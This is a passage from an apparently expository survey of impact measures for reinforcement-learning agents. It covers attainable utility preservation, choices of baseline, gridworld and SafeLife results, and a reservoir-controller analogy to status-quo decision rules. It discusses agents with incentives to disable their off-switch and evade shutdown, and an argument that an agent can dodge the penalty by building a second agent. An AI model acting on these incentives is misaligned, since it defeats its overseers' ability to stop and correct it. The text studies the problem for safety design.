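The same paper introduced a measure called attainable utility preservation. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions that the agent doesn't pursue but must remain able to pursue. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total future reward the agent could earn on goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ for the null action, the penalty is

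Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

The agent divides this penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the scale of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter, and then maximizes its task reward minus λ times the result.

The auxiliary goals don't need to include what the designers want. Turner and colleagues generated 30 of them at random, and even five were enough. They reason that a robot that breaks a factory's equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one its designers intended.

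The penalty covers gains as well as losses because a penalty on losses alone would never discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. If doing nothing would lead to a shutdown, an agent that disables the switch can pursue every auxiliary goal better than one that is off.

Comparing a single step can also miss delayed effects. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, γ is 0.996, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. Disabling it now is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, although the choice is between staying on and shutting down. An inaction rollout fixes this. The agent simulates taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps, and compares the result with doing nothing throughout.

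Turner and colleagues tested variants of the method in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
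| Same, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Same, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Same, only losses count | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The table is stronger evidence about baselines than about which measure is better. Relative reachability failed the vase test because of its baseline and the off-switch test because it counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests if it used their design choices.

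### The open door

The stepwise baseline does not account for effects the agent has already set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must open the front door to leave the house and go to a store. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside, so the agent should close the door behind it.

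With a rollout, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, because doing nothing afterwards would let the vase break. The penalty applies even if the agent later closes the door. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no penalty, while closing it takes an extra step. If the penalty covers gains too, closing the door is also penalized, because it saves a vase that would break under the null action.

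The inertia rule had the same problem when the controller's signal dropped out for a day and the shut gate became the new status quo.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore went back to running the baseline from the start. In that baseline the agent never left the house and the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door. By their definition, an agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy earns more than the baseline policy when the task reward is set to zero and only the side-effect term remains. They prove that their method, which rewards the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks, creates no such incentive in a deterministic environment.

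In the sushi gridworld, an agent with this reward took the sushi in every episode without the baseline and in none with it. An agent that learned approximate values, as it would have to in a larger environment, interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

Going back to a baseline set at the start brings back the problem of the vase on the belt, since the agent again has a reason to undo its own rescue. Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both offset the agent's earlier actions, but only closing the door is desirable. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the effect being offset is part of the task. An open door is only a means of getting to the store, whereas an intact vase is the purpose of the rescue. They suggest letting the task reward make this distinction. If the agent gets reward for every step on which the vase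 is intact, it loses reward by putting the vase back.

Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also outweigh harmful side effects of keeping the task done. Many tasks also have no clear finished state, and an agent that keeps earning points after it finishes has a reason to avoid being shut down. They propose using a causal model of the environment to protect the effects of completing the task while letting the agent undo its other effects, but they explain how only for tasks with a definite goal state.

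Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest a compromise in which the agent compares a whole plan for the next few steps with doing nothing over the same steps. Within that window, it has a reason to undo its side effects, for example by closing a door it opened. Changes from before the window are part of the baseline, so it has no reason to reverse something it did long ago that people now rely on. The designers have to choose the length of the window, which determines the changes the agent has a reason to undo.

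### SafeLife

Gridworlds with one vase and one belt make failures easy to see, but they leave little room for unexpected behavior. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. Fragile green patterns that aren't part of its reward lie in the way. Some levels also have "spawners" that produce yellow cells at random.

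The researchers scored side effects by comparing the board after the agent finished to the board as it would have been without the agent. Because chance makes a single comparison unreliable, they averaged over 1,000 later states of each board. They used this inaction baseline only for testing. In training, they penalized the agent for each cell that differed from its starting state, which takes little computation. The results below are averages over 100 levels. Agents and random cells produce a yellow score of about 0.1 even if the agent never touches a yellow cell.

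| Task | Penalty weight | Share of task done | Change to green patterns | Change to yellow patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, no spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | None present |
| Create patterns, no spawners | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | None present |
| Remove patterns, spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Remove patterns, spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Remove patterns, spawners | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

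On boards without spawners, the penalty made the agent somewhat safer and modestly reduced its performance. On boards with spawners, it led the agent to destroy the yellow patterns, because new yellow cells moved the board away from its starting state. This is the sushi problem on a larger scale. In a third task, the agent only had to find the exit. A penalty weight of 0.1 cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage to green patterns.

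In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks. They used a single auxiliary goal, taken from a small network trained to compress random views of the board into one number. They compared the resulting agent with one trained by the same standard algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
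|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Slightly higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About equal |
| Create patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns, spawners | 39% | 111% |

The researchers also trained an agent with a starting-state penalty. It disturbed fewer green cells than attainable utility preservation when removing patterns and when creating them among many green cells, but it earned less reward. With spawners on the board, it usually earned none. The stepwise baseline therefore helped most where the board changed by itself, as the sushi test would suggest. The researchers tested the agents on the same levels used for training, so these results don't show how well the method carries over to new ones. The penalty's weight also had to be chosen carefully, because above a certain value the agent stopped moving.

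### When doing nothing is unsafe

All the inaction baselines treat the null action as harmless, but the highway example from Lindner and colleagues shows that this assumption fails in tasks requiring continuous control. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed a related problem. If an agent is driving on a winding road, taking the null action at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a deviation from a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for it. At the reservoir, the null action shuts the gate, so a stepwise baseline penalizes the controller for sending its usual signal but not for letting the river run dry.

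Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) write that it should represent what happens by default, "rather than a safe course of action". On their view, a bad default isn't a side effect, because the agent didn't cause it. Lindner and colleagues think the baseline should be a policy that harms neither the environment nor the agent. Krakovna and colleagues' view works for assigning responsibility, but a penalty also steers the agent toward the baseline. If the penalty's weight is large enough, the agent does what the baseline does. The baseline then serves as the agent's default action, so it needs to be safe.

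Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a policy they know to be safe and use that as the baseline. For the car, this might mean following the road. But someone has to do this for each task, which they warn can take a long time and isn't always feasible, and impact measures were supposed to save designers from specifying such things by hand. At the reservoir, the engineers would also have to decide whether "safe" means keeping the present release or holding the lake at today's level. Those two baselines led the inertia rule to choose K and Q respectively, so expertise about gates wouldn't be enough to decide between them.

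Marklund and colleagues mention another baseline, proposed by Kosoy, which judges an agent against the expected performance of one that delegates to a human at every step. It does not require specifying a safe policy. It is a good baseline for a task the human could do alone, but at the reservoir someone would have to answer every hour.

### When every action has a large impact

In some environments, small causes have large effects. For example, moving a robot's arm disturbs the air, which changes the weather some weeks later. Lindner and colleagues argue that in such an environment every action is far from the baseline, so the agent either does nothing or escapes effective control.

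Adjusting the penalty's weight may not help. Suppose a careful action earns 5 points and a careless one earns 6, while the null action earns nothing and incurs no penalty. Because of the weather, either action deviates from the baseline by 10, and the careless one also does 1 point of real damage. With weight λ, the careful action is worth 5 − 10λ and the careless one 6 − 11λ. The careful action beats the careless one only if λ is above 1, but it beats doing nothing only if λ is below 0.5, so no weight makes the agent choose it. Without the weather, any weight above 1 would work.

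An agent that predicts better foresees more of the irrelevant consequences of its actions, which makes the problem worse. Describing the world in coarser terms, such as by omitting the positions of individual clouds, would hide only the smaller disturbances. Lindner and colleagues think a more promising approach is to compare probabilities instead of single courses of events. If the weather was unpredictable anyway, an action that changes it may leave the chance of rain next month about the same. In 2021 they knew of no working impact measure that did this, although Wainwright and Eckersley had used a similar comparison to score their tests.

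An impact measure needs some standard for which effects are bad, even if it ignores the weather. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It might choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more of something harmless, such as oxygen. To prevent this, the designers must say how bad each kind of waste is, but they may have no single answer if their values are incomplete.

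### What later work has kept

The experiments above date from 2018 to 2020 and used small agents on simulated boards. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 keep the penalty but change the baseline or add something to it.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu et al., 2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline and averages the losses across random value functions. Its gridworld is based on a Chinese story in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. The agent has to reach a goal and can smash vats on the way. With no one trapped, the penalty raised the share of vats left intact from 4% to over 99%. In another layout, a person was trapped in a vat on the shortest path. An agent without the penalty freed the person 98.7% of the time, but only because it took that path. The penalty reduced this to 0.3%. The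 person stays trapped if the agent does nothing, so leaving them there does not deviate from the baseline.

Tong and colleagues fixed this by adding a second term, which estimates how each action changes the other person's prospects compared with the null action and rewards the agent for improving them. With both terms, the agent freed the person 99.8% of the time. The fix required the designers to know in advance that someone might need help.

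*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes attainable utility preservation one of five weighted parts of an assistant's utility function, and proves that the best first action is then always one with minimum impact. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use the same form of penalty but replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers. Their baseline is a designated cautious action, and the penalty's weight adjusts during use.

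In language models, the baseline is often another model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective for training on human feedback as

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a reference model, often the same model before this stage, and KL measures how much their probabilities for each output differ. The aim is to stop the model from exploiting errors in the learned reward. This baseline is familiar behavior, not inaction, and the deviation is in the text and not in the world. If a model operated the gate, a shift in probability from "shut" to "close" would cost as much as an equal shift from "open" to "close", although only the second would affect the river.

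Training can still push agents toward doing nothing. *RLVP* (2026), which studies training with verifiable penalties, describes an "inaction trap" in which an agent avoids every penalty by achieving nothing. When the researchers trained agents with a penalty but no outcome reward, success fell to zero in every run. They recommend penalizing agents only for actions, not for omissions, and adding credit for doing the right thing. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants that act without waiting for a request, treats staying silent as one of four modes, alongside asking, assisting and acting. Silence then has benefits and drawbacks, and isn't automatically the baseline.

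### How far the parallel with default rules goes

A starting-state baseline resembles a status quo that is a state of the world and stays fixed over a series of choices. The inaction baseline is also fixed, but it is a course of events. A stepwise baseline resembles a status quo that moves with each choice, as when the controller treats every change it accepts as its new starting point.

Attainable utility preservation compares each action with the null action across many value functions, much as the inertia rule compares each option with the status quo. Suppose we count only losses and forbid every loss. The agent may then take action a only if

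Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ Qᵢ(s, ∅) for every i.

An action is permitted only if no value function scores it below the baseline. If the agent takes the permitted action with the highest task reward, it follows Masatlioglu and Ok's rule, with the null action as the status quo and task reward as the second criterion. When the agent has finitely many actions, a large enough weight on losses has the same effect as forbidding them.

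If we apply this to the controller's two scores with N as the baseline, only N and P are permitted. K is forbidden because keeping the present release lowers the farms' score from 8 to 5. With K as the baseline and the second gate installed, K, R and T are permitted.

The parallel with a moving status quo holds only where doing nothing preserves what the agent has. Mandler's proof that inertia is safe compares each new option with what the agent already has, whereas the stepwise baseline compares it with what would follow from the null action. Suppose each hour without a signal lowers both of the reservoir's scores by 1. Starting from 5 and 5, the controller may accept 4 and 4, then 3 and 3, and so on. It obeys the strict rule at every step because it never falls below its baseline, yet both scores end up lower than they started.

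Actual impact measures also average losses instead of forbidding them, so a large enough reward can outweigh a loss. Suppose K is the baseline and the task reward for P is 4 points higher. P is 2 points worse for the river and no worse for the farms, an average loss of 1, so the controller switches to P whenever λ is below 4. Under the inertia rule, the controller would keep K however large the reward. Some limits need to be this strict. *Proactive Service Agents* holds that authorization can't be only a soft penalty that a large enough benefit outweighs.

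Penalizing gains makes the measure differ even more from the inertia rule. R improves on K by 1 point for the river and 2 for the farms, an average change of 1.5. If R also earns 1 more point of task reward and λ is 1, the controller loses half a point by switching. It therefore keeps K, which is a mistake by its own values because R dominates K.

The off-switch test shows why designers might want to penalize gains in an agent's abilities. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to pursue every auxiliary goal. If those goals were its admissible value functions, disabling the switch would dominate the null action, and an agent following the inertia rule would disable it. But penalizing gains doesn't fully protect against this. Naiff and Goel review an argument that an agent can avoid the penalty by building a second agent, whose abilities the measure doesn't count.

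The auxiliary goals are stand-ins, and nobody needs to hold the values they express. With 30 random goals, almost any action will make at least one harder to achieve. If each goal were equally likely to gain or lose, independently of the others, the chance that an action harmed none of them would be about one in a billion. Turner and colleagues' results suggest that the goals tend to become easier or harder to achieve together, so the true chance is higher, but a rule against harming any goal would still forbid many actions for the sake of goals nobody has. Averaging makes sense for these goals because they are meant to detect large disruptions. It is much harder to justify for the river and the farms, because their scores are admissible value functions and a loss on either is a loss to someone.
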